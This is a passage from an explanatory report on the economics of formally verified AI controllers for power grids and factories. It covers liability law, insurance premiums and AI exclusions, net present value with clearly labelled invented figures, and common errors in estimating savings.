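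Companies in the older cases also used formal methods for only part of the work. The British firm Praxis wrote a formal specification for most of a software design tool but then wrote the code by hand. The product seemed less troublesome than usual, though Craigen and colleagues couldn't tell whether to credit the specification, the programming method or the talented staff. After SACEM, the French manufacturer chose the B method for a train speed control system because it considered it cost-effective, but skipped part of the proof to meet a deadline.

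*Survey on the Barriers to the Industrial Adoption of Formal Methods* found that 18 of 31 respondents had seen use of formal methods increase over the previous five years. Its proposals for increasing use further included customer requirements and more credit towards DO-178C certification. Both would help, but the need for them suggests that the benefits alone weren't persuading enough companies.

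### What grids and factories have in common with chips

| Trait | Chips | Cloud services | Grid dispatch | Factory control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The company bears the cost of errors | Yes, through recalls | Largely, through outages and lost customers | Partly, since a blackout hurts the public most | Mostly, except for harm to neighbours |
| Stable specification | Yes | Fairly, within one design | Partly, since plants and market rules change | Often, for limits such as temperature |
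| Mass reuse | Millions of copies | Millions of customers | Little | Good for standard equipment |
| Model close to reality | Very | Fairly | Good for power flow, weaker for weather and demand | Good for simple machines, weaker for living cells |

Factories are more like the voluntary adopters than grids are, particularly when one supplier sells the same machine to many factories. The supplier can then spread the cost of a proof across those sales, as in the earlier example of a hundred buildings with the same cooling equipment. A grid operator would have to pay for most of the work alone.

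Experience can make repeated approvals much cheaper. Tudor (2018), in *Collected stopgap measures (Hoare)*, a mailing-list post by a verification specialist, recalls that a team needed six person-years to analyse the first 18,000 lines of an aircraft's flight software, but later analysed all 350,000 lines in four person-months. The later analysis took about 1/350 of the work per line, though Tudor stresses that the team had tuned its tools to that problem. A supplier of factory dryers could build up similar experience, but one that moved from a grid to a drug factory would lose much of it.

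Owners can also avoid certifying most of the controller. Chemical plants commonly separate the system that runs the process from a simpler system that shuts it down in an emergency, and the strictest requirements apply to the shutdown system. Littlewood and colleagues recommend this kind of separation for the most critical functions. As with the checked backups described earlier, the AI that runs the process may need no proof of its own. This works less well for a grid, which can't simply shut down.

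The part of a verified controller that customers are most likely to buy without being required to is therefore a small safety filter or checker for common equipment. Its specification can be short, and its supplier can sell it many times and keep the same proof when customers replace the AI. A proof about a whole dispatch controller has few of these advantages, so it will probably sell only if a regulator requires it or permits something profitable in return for it.

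## Liability and insurance as sources of reward

An owner that is free to choose whether to use a verified controller gains from preventing an accident only if it would have had to pay for the damage. Liability law determines how much it would have to pay, and insurance turns that uncertain cost into a yearly premium. Suppose an unverified controller has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing an accident that costs other people £50 million, and a verified one would cut the chance to 0.2 per cent. The expected harm would fall from £500,000 to £100,000 a year. Depending on the legal rule, the owner's gain could be anywhere from nothing to more than £400,000 a year.

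### One accident, three rules

Under *negligence*, the owner pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. The American judge Learned Hand suggested in 1947 that omitting a precaution is negligent if the precaution would have cost less than the expected harm it prevents. By that test, a court could expect the owner to have a proof if the proof costs less than £400,000 a year. An owner without one would then face the full £500,000 of expected liability, while an owner with one would owe nothing.

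But if courts don't expect a proof, a careful owner owes nothing with or without one, so the proof saves it no money. Current US law is closer to this case. Noema's *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It* explains that AI developers in the US are generally liable only if they skipped well-established precautions that would have prevented the injury, and proofs for AI controllers are not well established. Courts could still come to expect them. In 1932 Hand's court held tugboat owners liable for barges lost in a storm because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings, although few tugs carried radios at the time.

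Under *strict liability*, the owner pays for the harm however careful it was. A proof then saves exactly as much as it prevents.

A legal *safe harbour* protects companies from claims if they meet set conditions. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) calls this a "carrot", in which developers get immunity in exchange for steps such as independent audits and disclosure. If the condition were a proof certificate, the owner would save the whole £500,000 even if the proof covered the wrong hazards and prevented no harm.

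| Rule | Yearly value of a proof that cuts the risk to 0.2% | Yearly value of a proof that prevents nothing |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence, if courts expect a proof | £500,000 | Up to £500,000, if the court doesn't notice the weakness |
| Negligence, if courts don't expect one | £0 | £0 |
| Strict liability | £400,000 | £0 |
| Safe harbour for certified controllers | £500,000 | £500,000 |

Real courts are less predictable than the table suggests, so a proof also has some value as evidence. If the proof lowered the chance of a finding of carelessness from 40 to 10 per cent, as well as cutting the risk of an accident, the owner's expected liability would fall from £200,000 to £10,000 a year. But a proof comes with a written list of assumptions, which would help the injured person's lawyers if the owner knew that one of them was doubtful and did nothing.

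Capping liability instead of removing it would do little to fix the safe harbour. With a cap of £10 million for certified controllers, a good proof would be worth £480,000 a year and a useless one £400,000. The safe harbour therefore has to require a good world model, checked by independent tests and a runtime monitor, as well as a certificate.

### A wrong transformer rating

Suppose a supplier sells a verified controller for a local electricity network. The proof is mathematically valid, but the world model overstates the rating of one transformer. The controller overloads that transformer, and the resulting fire injures a resident and burns down a house and a bakery.

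The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) makes manufacturers strictly liable for defective products, explicitly including software. It applies to products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. The start date in the original text was after 9 December, which would have left products first sold on the 9th uncovered, because the old law stops covering new products that day. The Council of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2025) corrected the date.

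The injured resident and the owner of the house could claim from the supplier if the controller was less safe than people are entitled to expect. A controller that sets fire to a transformer probably is. The supplier could avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, but that defence wouldn't work here because an engineer could have read the rating on the transformer. The supplier also couldn't reduce what it owes the victims by blaming the network operator for sending the wrong figure, though it might recover some of the money from the operator afterwards.

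The baker couldn't claim for the ovens under the directive, because it excludes property used only for work. The directive also compensates people rather than companies. Contracts and national law would therefore govern claims for most of the damage from a failed factory controller, such as spoiled stock and lost production.

Several other provisions matter for verified controllers:

- A company that develops a controller for its own use counts as its manufacturer. So does an operator that substantially modifies a bought controller, for example by retraining it in a way that adds a new hazard, and puts it back into service.
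- A supplier that still controls updates can be liable for failing to provide one that safety requires. If the operator replaces a transformer and the supplier leaves the old one in the model, the supplier can't rely on the model having been right at the time of sale.
- For a product meant to prevent damage, such as a safety filter, courts must take into account any failure to do so.
- If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, and the claimant shows that one is likely, the court must presume it. The supplier can try to rebut the presumption.

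A proof could help with that rebuttal by ruling out errors in the controller's decisions, but a claimant could still challenge the model behind the proof. A claimant with a plausible case can also ask the court to order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence, which could include the model. If the supplier refuses, the court presumes a defect.

The European Commission proposed a second law in 2022, the AI Liability Directive, for claims based on fault. The resident would still have had to show carelessness, such as a failure to check the rating, but the court could then have presumed that the carelessness caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement, so each country's fault rules still apply.

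In England, a negligence claim would depend on whether a competent engineer would have checked the rating. Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* reports that the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts, concluded in 2026 that existing law can resolve most disputes over harm from AI. The taskforce also found that professionals can be liable for failing to use AI when a competent colleague would have. The same reasoning might one day apply to engineers who don't use a proof.

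Britain's strict liability rules date from 1987 and were written with physical goods in mind. The Law Commission's *Product liability* proposes extending them to software and AI systems and presuming a defect in exceptionally difficult cases, while keeping the existing defences. The consultation runs until 14 January 2027, and the Commission expects to publish final recommendations late that year. If Parliament adopts them, the transformer case should have much the same outcome as in the EU.

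The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists "inadequate liability and redress mechanisms" among ten gaps in Britain's framework for AI safety. The MPs also suggest that AI developers may need to be placed under a statutory duty to prevent harm. A proof could help a developer show that it had complied if Parliament required only reasonable steps, but a proof based on the wrong rating would be no defence if the duty were absolute.

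American law varies by state. California's main AI safety law, SB 53, requires large AI companies to report risks and safeguards. Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*, point out that the law limits financial penalties to $1 million and, unlike an earlier bill that the governor vetoed, does not focus on liability for harm. SB 53 would not help the resident, who would have to sue under the state's ordinary rules on negligence and defective products.

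Two Senate bills from 2025 would push federal law in opposite directions. The AI LEAD Act would treat AI systems as products and let people sue over defective designs, so the resident would have a claim. The RISE Act would protect developers from many claims over errors when professionals such as doctors and engineers use their AI, provided the developers publish details of how the AI works. Basing protection on disclosure has a weakness, since a supplier that had published its mistaken model might be immune.

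### A saving of half a million pounds

An insurer sets the premium at the expected loss plus a *loading*, an extra percentage for its expenses, profit and the risk of a bad year:

premium = chance of loss × size of loss × (1 + loading)

If an insurer adds a 30 per cent loading to the expected loss, covering a 1 per cent yearly chance of a £50 million loss costs £650,000 a year. If a proof reduces that chance to 0.2 per cent, the premium falls to £130,000, which saves the owner £520,000 a year. An insured owner can't add the £400,000 reduction in expected liability to this saving, because the lower premium already includes it.

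The insurer has to believe the 0.2 per cent, however. Suppose it thinks there is only a 50 per cent chance that the model is good enough for the proof to work as claimed, and that otherwise the risk stays at 1 per cent. It will then price the cover at a 0.6 per cent risk. It may also charge a higher loading because the product is unfamiliar:

| Insurer's confidence in the model | Risk it charges for | Saving with 30% loading | Saving with 60% loading |
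|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.2% | £520,000 | £490,000 |
| 75% | 0.4% | £390,000 | £330,000 |
| 50% | 0.6% | £260,000 | £170,000 |
| 25% | 0.8% | £130,000 | £10,000 |

The savings are relative to the £650,000 premium for a conventional controller. The chance that the model is inadequate adds directly to the proved limit, so an insurer that puts that chance at 1 per cent a year can't justify any discount on the basis of the proof alone.

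Even the full £520,000 is small next to the costs in the invented dispatch example, where upkeep alone was £2 million a year. But if a safety filter cost £1 million and reduced risk by the same amount, the lower premium would pay for it in about two years.

### Insurers back away

Many insurers are now limiting their cover for AI instead of adjusting its price. In January 2026, the organisation that drafts model policies for American insurers introduced a standard exclusion for harm from generative AI, according to the law firm Fenwick. Insurers can choose whether to add it to general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to other people. *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reports 2,369 records of such exclusions in force by August, and no replacement cover from insurers operating under the states' standard licensing rules.

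PYMNTS's *Big Insurance Backs Away From AI Risk and Startups Rush In* reports that Berkshire Hathaway, Chubb and Travelers asked state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related damage, and that regulators approved more than 80 per cent of the requests. W. R. Berkley proposed a broader exclusion, covering claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, according to AI Central's *The coverage gap*. That would rule out cover for a verified controller, however good its proof. AIG also asked for permission to exclude AI claims, but told a regulator it had no immediate plans to do so.

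A neural network that sets the output of power plants isn't generative AI in the usual sense, so the standard exclusion might not apply to it. But if a language model wrote the world model, an insurer could argue that an accident arose out of generative AI. In *Arising Out of AI?*, Lyons (2026) expects disputes over the new exclusions. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

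Specialists are starting to fill the gap in AI insurance. Since 2018, the reinsurer Munich Re has offered cover for AI models that perform worse than promised, using performance data to estimate how often that will happen. Trout's *Insurance might be the key to making AI secure* describes a start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, that develops standards, audits and risk models for insurers. In a survey for Gallagher's *How is the insurance industry likely to respond to emerging AI-related exposures?*, 40 per cent of respondents expected new policies for AI risks, 36 per cent expected adapted questionnaires at renewal, and 31 per cent expected insurers to require strong risk management.

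These insurers and brokers mostly look at tests, audits and management, and none appears to advertise a discount for a proof certificate. Supporters can reply that proofs become more valuable when insurers exclude AI from coverage. The insurer Mosaic said AI was too much of a "black box" for anyone to establish liability, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*. A written model and a checked proof would make a controller less opaque. If an insurer agreed to cover the controller because of them, and the owner's lenders required insurance, the proof could be worth the controller's whole profit instead of a discount on the premium.

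### Boilers, reactors and passwords

Insurers have improved safety before. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company opened in 1866, a year after the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded and killed more than 1,100 people. Its engineers inspected boilers before the company insured them and periodically afterwards, and it could withdraw cover from owners who ignored their advice. Boiler insurers have often spent more on inspections than on claims. Governments later made inspection compulsory in many places, so the fall in explosions was not due to insurers alone.

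Boilers suited this approach because many were similar, and an inspector could see corrosion before it caused an accident. An inspector of a verified controller would similarly need to compare the model with the equipment.

Owners of American nuclear reactors partly insure one another. The law requires each nuclear site to have about $500 million of liability cover from a pool of insurers. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to roughly $160 million per reactor, which brings the total to about $16 billion. Every owner therefore has a financial interest in the safety of the others. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the industry set up a body that inspects and grades its plants, and the industry's own property insurer takes those grades into account.

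*Bootstrapping Frontier AI Governance by Mutualizing Risk* (Dattani, 2026) proposes a similar mutual insurer for leading AI companies, which would enforce standards and review incidents. Grid operators could also form one. But nuclear owners had little choice about joining theirs, because the law required the insurance and they couldn't run a reactor without a licence.

Cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent but may be a closer one, since both it and controllers involve software that changes often and hidden flaws that many customers share. In a 2019 study of more than 100 American cyber policies, Sasha Romanosky and colleagues at the research organisation RAND found that insurers asked customers long lists of questions about security, but many charged a flat rate or based the price on factors such as revenue and industry. Only the more sophisticated pricing formulas took security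 measures into account, so a company that improved its security might have paid the same premium as before.

Many insurers began to require a second login step in addition to a password after ransomware losses rose around 2020 and showed that this precaution mattered. Verified controllers have no comparable record of losses, and if they work well, such a record will build up slowly.

### From a proof to a fair premium

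The argument that insurers will price verified AI fairly relies on four premises. Insurers must cover the losses, they must be able to measure the risk, verified controllers must tend to cause fewer losses, and competition must make insurers pass the savings on to customers.

Exclusions are one reason to doubt that insurers will cover the losses, and weak liability is another. Weil and Arnold (2025) argue that insurance alone is unlikely to make companies pay for the harm they cause, because a company that doesn't expect to pay has little reason to insure. Utilities often have legal or contractual limits on what they owe after a power cut. If a £50 million accident costs the owner only £10 million, the full premium saving falls from £520,000 to £104,000. *Insuring emerging risks* (2025) recommends strict liability for some AI harms and compulsory insurance for some AI systems. Both would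 make insurers more likely to cover the losses, but they require new laws.

Measuring the risk from past losses would take a long time. To be 95 per cent sure that the yearly chance of an accident is no more than 0.2 per cent, an insurer would need about 1,500 controller-years without an accident, or 15 years with 100 controllers. Insurers can use engineering estimates instead, as they do for reactors, and a precise world model should help. But insurers have misjudged complicated models before. *Why insurance companies should encourage solid AI risk management* notes that some insurers suffered heavy losses in the 2008 financial crisis because they couldn't properly assess opaque mortgage investments.

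Even a sound proof may not mean fewer losses, because owners can use it to take more risk. Much of the profit from proofs in the earlier examples came from running a power line or a factory closer to its limit. If an owner cuts its safety margin until the yearly chance of an accident is back at 1 per cent, the owner gains the extra capacity but should get no insurance discount. Adding the full gain in capacity to the full saving on insurance would therefore count some of the benefit twice.

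Competition could also discourage insurers from examining proofs. Suppose one insurer spends £300,000 checking a world model and offers the owner a discount. A rival can see the discount, assume the check went well and offer a slightly lower price without paying for its own check. Insurers that expect this won't want to pay for the first check. Independent auditors could solve the problem if owners paid them and every insurer could use the results, though the auditors would then depend on the companies they assess for income.

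Schwarcz and Wolff think liability insurers are unlikely to price AI cover in ways that encourage companies to reduce their risks. A reply published by the Institute for Law & AI argues that insurers have considerable room to reduce harm and supports helping the market develop. The positions are partly compatible, because insurers did reduce harm from boilers and reactors, but they relied on inspectors, shared standards and legal requirements as well as premiums. Insurers seem most likely to price cover for verified controllers fairly in common factory equipment, where one supplier sells many similar machines and accidents are small enough to insure.

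Liability and insurance are least likely to reward the full value of a proof when it reduces the risk of a catastrophe. Suppose a national blackout would cost £10 billion, and a proof cuts its yearly chance from 0.1 to 0.02 per cent. The expected harm falls by £8 million a year. If the operator's policy pays at most £200 million, the premium falls by only about £208,000, because the insurer doesn't cover losses above that limit. The operator may not pay for them either, since it can go bankrupt.

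The problem is worse when controllers share a model. An insurer that covers 100 verified controllers for an annual premium of £130,000 each collects £13 million a year. If they all rely on the same mistaken model and fail in the same storm, with losses of £50 million each, the insurer owes £5 billion, or about 385 years of premiums. A careful insurer would limit how many such controllers it covers or charge far more for each. But using one model at many sites is also the best way to make the proof affordable.

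Governments can cover losses too large for insurers. But if a government does this for free, the owner gets no reward for reducing the risk. If it charges according to the risk, it has to judge whether the world model is right, and it has no more past catastrophes to learn from than insurers do.

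## Adding up the case for one deployment

An owner deciding whether to buy a verified controller has to weigh money it spends now against gains that start later. The net present value of the purchase combines the two:

value today = (G − U) × [1/(1 + r)ᵈ⁺¹ + … + 1/(1 + r)ᴺ] − K

K is the up-front cost of the world model, specification, proof and approval. G is the owner's yearly gain, including any lower insurance premium, and U is the yearly upkeep. The gain starts after a delay of d years and ends N years after the owner spends the money. The discount rate, r, is the yearly return the owner requires.

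G includes only the gain over the best unverified alternative that the regulator permits. *The Green Book* (2026), the UK government's guidance on appraising public spending, warns that business as usual doesn't mean doing nothing. A utility that turns down a verified controller may well buy a better conventional optimiser, in which case the baseline should include it.

### £10 million or £5 million a year

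In an invented case, a controller costs £15 million up front and £2 million a year to maintain, and the owner looks ten years ahead. If the controller gains £10 million a year after a one-year delay, the owner clears £8 million a year for nine years. At an 8 per cent discount rate, those nine payments are worth £46.3 million today, so the project is worth £31.3 million. The same sum for other gains, delays and rates gives:

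| Yearly gain | Delay | Value at 3.5% | Value at 8% | Value at 11% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| £10m | 1 year | £43.8m | £31.3m | £24.9m |
| £10m | 4 years | £22.1m | £12.2m | £7.3m |
| £5m | 1 year | £7.1m | £2.4m | £0.0m |
| £5m | 4 years | −£1.1m | −£4.8m | −£6.6m |

The UK government uses 3.5 per cent for most public projects. The 11 per cent column is there because companies often demand more than their capital costs them. Gormsen and Huber (2025), in *Firms’ Discount Rates and Investment*, collected the rates that large companies mention on calls with analysts, and found that they average 3 percentage points above the cost of capital. If capital costs the owner 8 per cent, it may therefore turn down a project that gains £5 million a year even when approval takes only a year. (The government's rate excludes inflation and companies' rates usually include it, which explains part of the difference.)

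At a discount rate of 8 per cent, waiting four years instead of one costs the £10 million project £19.1 million, more than the combined cost of the model, specification, proof and approval. This assumes that the gain ends in year ten whenever it starts, perhaps because the owner replaces the whole control system then. If the controller still ran for nine years after a four-year delay, the £10 million project would be worth £21.7 million and the £5 million project would lose £1.2 million.

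The owner can also calculate the annual gain needed to break even, which is £4.6 million with a one-year delay and £6.4 million with a four-year delay.

In the earlier dispatch example, an owner spent £30 million up front, gained £5 million a year and recovered its money in ten years, ignoring interest. With a discount rate of 8 per cent and a one-year delay, that owner loses £12.6 million over the ten years. But if the regulator bars every unverified controller, the gain is £25 million a year and the project is worth £103 million.

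### Five sites, one model

If five similar sites can share 70 per cent of the initial work, each pays £2.1 million for its part of the shared £10.5 million and £4.5 million for its own local work. That is £6.6 million per site instead of £15 million. With a £5 million gain and a four-year delay, each site has a net gain of £3.6 million instead of a net loss of £4.8 million. With only two sites, each would still have a net gain of £0.4 million.

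A heating experiment in an Indiana house suggests that 70 per cent is possible for simple equipment. Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025), in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, report that their first predictive controller took about 190 student-days. About 150 of those went on reusable groundwork such as databases and software, and 40 on the house itself. They estimate that another house would take about nine days. But their controller had no proof and needed no regulator's approval. Validation and talks with the people affected are mostly local work, so the shared part is probably smaller for a grid.

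The first site may still refuse. If it pays the full £15 million and publishes its model, it loses £4.8 million, while every later site pays only the £4.5 million for local work. A site that waits four years and then copies the model gains £4.2 million in present value, more than the £3.6 million it would gain by sharing the cost at the start. Each site therefore does better if another goes first, and perhaps none will do so.

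The first site also takes the risk that the regulator refuses approval. Even at the shared price of £6.6 million, it needs at least a 65 per cent chance of approval to break even, assuming a refusal wastes the whole amount. Later sites can see whether the regulator approved the first.

The UK government's guidance lists public goods and co-ordination failures among the reasons for public funding, and this case has some of both. A grant of £4.8 million would let the first site break even. If the grant required that site to publish the model, four later sites would gain £16.7 million between them. The grant would achieve nothing if the first site would have gone ahead and published anyway.

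Britain's Strategic Innovation Fund could help. It invests £500 million from consumers' bills in energy networks (Innovate UK, 2026), and its delivery groups are meant to share what projects learn (UKRI, *Ofgem SIF*). In a 2026 round, Ofgem offered up to £200,000 for a five-month first phase and required at least 10 per cent of the cost to come from private funds. The £200,000 is about 1 per cent of the £15 million in the invented case. It might be enough to find out whether a network has the data for a world model, but not to build one.

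A shared library could also cut the cost for every site. ARIA plans to release its verification toolkit as open source (ARIA, 2025), but Ammann's thesis leaves open how to maintain it once the programme ends. If poor maintenance added £500,000 a year to each site's upkeep, the £3.6 million gain would fall to £1.9 million.

A commercial supplier could instead pay for the shared work and charge each site for it, which would need no grant. But a site with a £5 million gain and a four-year delay would pay at most £5.7 million, so the supplier would need at least two customers to avoid a loss.

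### What cheaper assurance already provides

An owner can also get some of the gain without a full proof. The invented figures below compare four ways of using the same AI. Gains are relative to today's method and are calculated with a one-year delay and an 8 per cent discount rate. The last column shows how much better off the owner would be with a full proof than with the method in that row.

| Method | Up front | Yearly gain | Yearly upkeep | Value today | Extra value of a full proof |
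|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing, with tight limits on what the AI may do | £2m | £3m | £0.5m | £12.5m | £18.8m |
| Human approval of each decision | £1m | £4m | £1m | £16.4m | £14.9m |
| Runtime monitor with a proven backup | £5m | £8m | £1m | £35.5m | −£4.2m |
| Full proof | £15m | £10m | £2m | £31.3m | |

Human approval costs £1 million a year here because keeping two people on duty at all hours takes about ten staff. It also limits the gain, since people can't approve a decision every few seconds. The monitor loses some of the gain whenever the backup takes over.

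The fully proved controller would be worth £4.2 million less to the owner than the monitor and backup, although a supplier could truthfully say that it is worth £31.3 million more than today's method. It would cost another £10 million and earn only £1 million more a year after annual costs. To justify the extra spending, it would have to gain at least £2.7 million a year more than the monitor and backup before those costs, instead of £2 million.

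Supporters can reply that the owner may not have this choice. If no safe backup exists and the regulator would require human approval without the full proof, the proof adds £14.9 million. If the regulator accepts only the full proof, it is worth the whole £31.3 million.

Starting with the monitor also lets the owner postpone the decision on the full proof. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that the backup takes over so often that the gain is only £5 million a year, and a 75 per cent chance that it is £9 million. The average is still £8 million, so paying for the full proof at once still loses £4.2 million. But the owner could run the monitor for a year and buy the proof only if the gain turned out to be £5 million. The proof would then add another £4 million a year after upkeep. Allowing for another year's delay and the 75 per cent chance that the owner never buys the proof, the option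 to upgrade is worth about £2 million today. The UK government's guidance recommends this kind of calculation, called real options analysis, for uncertain projects that are hard to reverse. The calculation applies here only if the monitor and backup can become part of the fully proved system, as they do in the design that Ammann describes.

Sometimes the owner can copy what a predictive controller does using simpler controls. At the Berkeley office, according to Henze and colleagues, the building's engineers programmed schedules that imitated the predictive controller and achieved much of its energy saving with far less complexity. If the schedules kept three quarters of the $26,000 a year estimated earlier, running the full controller would add only $6,500 a year, less than its estimated upkeep of $12,000. But the engineers needed the predictive controller first, to learn what to imitate.

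### Five signs of a bad estimate

Suppose a supplier values its controller at £253 million, based on a saving of £40 million a year for ten years and a cost of £15 million. Correcting five common mistakes one after another, with invented figures and an 8 per cent discount rate, turns that into a loss:

| Sign of a bad estimate | Check | Yearly gain after the correction | Value today |
|---|---|---|---|
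| Total value quoted as the gain | Find out whose bills fall, and count only the buyer's share (here half) | £20m | £119m |
| Simulated savings treated as operating savings | Ask for measurements from a whole site, over at least a month | £8m | £39m |
| Weak baseline | Subtract what the best permitted alternative would gain (here £3m) | £5m | £19m |
| Upkeep left out | Ask what last year's changes to the plant would have cost to model and prove again (here £2m) | £3m | £5m |
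| Delay priced at zero | Ask how long similar approvals took, and start the gain after that (here four years) | £3m, from year five | −£5m |

The correction for simulation is based on building controls. Khabbazi and Pergantis found that commercial buildings cut their energy costs by an average of 14 per cent in field tests that measured the old controller's performance, and by 35 per cent in tests that only simulated it. The 35 per cent comes from three tests, so £8 million may be too harsh a correction. For energy use, where there were 80 tests, the average savings were 17 per cent with measurement and 23 per cent with simulation. Khabbazi and Pergantis suggest that the gap could come from errors in the building models, which can be as large as the savings, and from researchers' unconscious bias in adjusting those models.

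Real measurements can mislead too, if they cover only part of a site. When a controller lets one room cool down, heat flows in from the rooms next door, and their heating has to work harder. Khabbazi and Kircher (2026), in *Small HVAC Control Demonstrations in Larger Buildings Often Overestimate Savings*, proved a formula for the error. With two zones and steady prices, the overestimate as a share of the true saving is

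how easily heat flows to the neighbouring zone ÷ how easily it flows outdoors

In their simulated example the ratio is 2, so the apparent saving should be about three times the true one. Over five cold days, heating the controlled zone cost $1.83 less, a saving of 18 per cent, but heating the rest of the building cost $1.21 more, so the saving for the whole building was $0.62, or 1.5 per cent. They found 46 papers on field tests in part of a commercial building, and none explicitly corrected for this. A grid controller could cause a similar error by shifting power onto a neighbour's lines, so the check should include the neighbour's costs.

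The buyer should also check that the service stayed the same. In the Indiana house, Mulayim and colleagues found that predictive control saved 18 per cent of the heat pump's energy, but it also kept the house 0.8 °C cooler on average. After they adjusted for indoor temperature, the saving was 11 per cent. Their test lasted a month, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for the unadjusted figure ran from 4 to 31 per cent. A buyer could redo the investment calculation at 4 per cent to see whether the project still pays.

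Good figures for upkeep are hard to find. Only 13 of the 104 papers that Khabbazi and Pergantis reviewed reported the costs of deployment, operation and maintenance or discussed related difficulties. A buyer may therefore have to ask for a fixed-price maintenance contract that covers changes to the model and the proof, so that the supplier would bear the risk of upkeep costing more than estimated.

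An estimate that avoids all five mistakes can still be too optimistic. The UK government tells officials to raise their estimates of cost and duration and lower their estimates of benefits, preferably by as much as similar forecasts were wrong in the past. Suppose the up-front cost and upkeep are both 20 per cent higher than planned, the gain is 20 per cent lower, and approval takes two years instead of one. The project with a £10 million gain is worth £9.6 million instead of £31.3 million, and the one with a £5 million gain loses £10.1 million.
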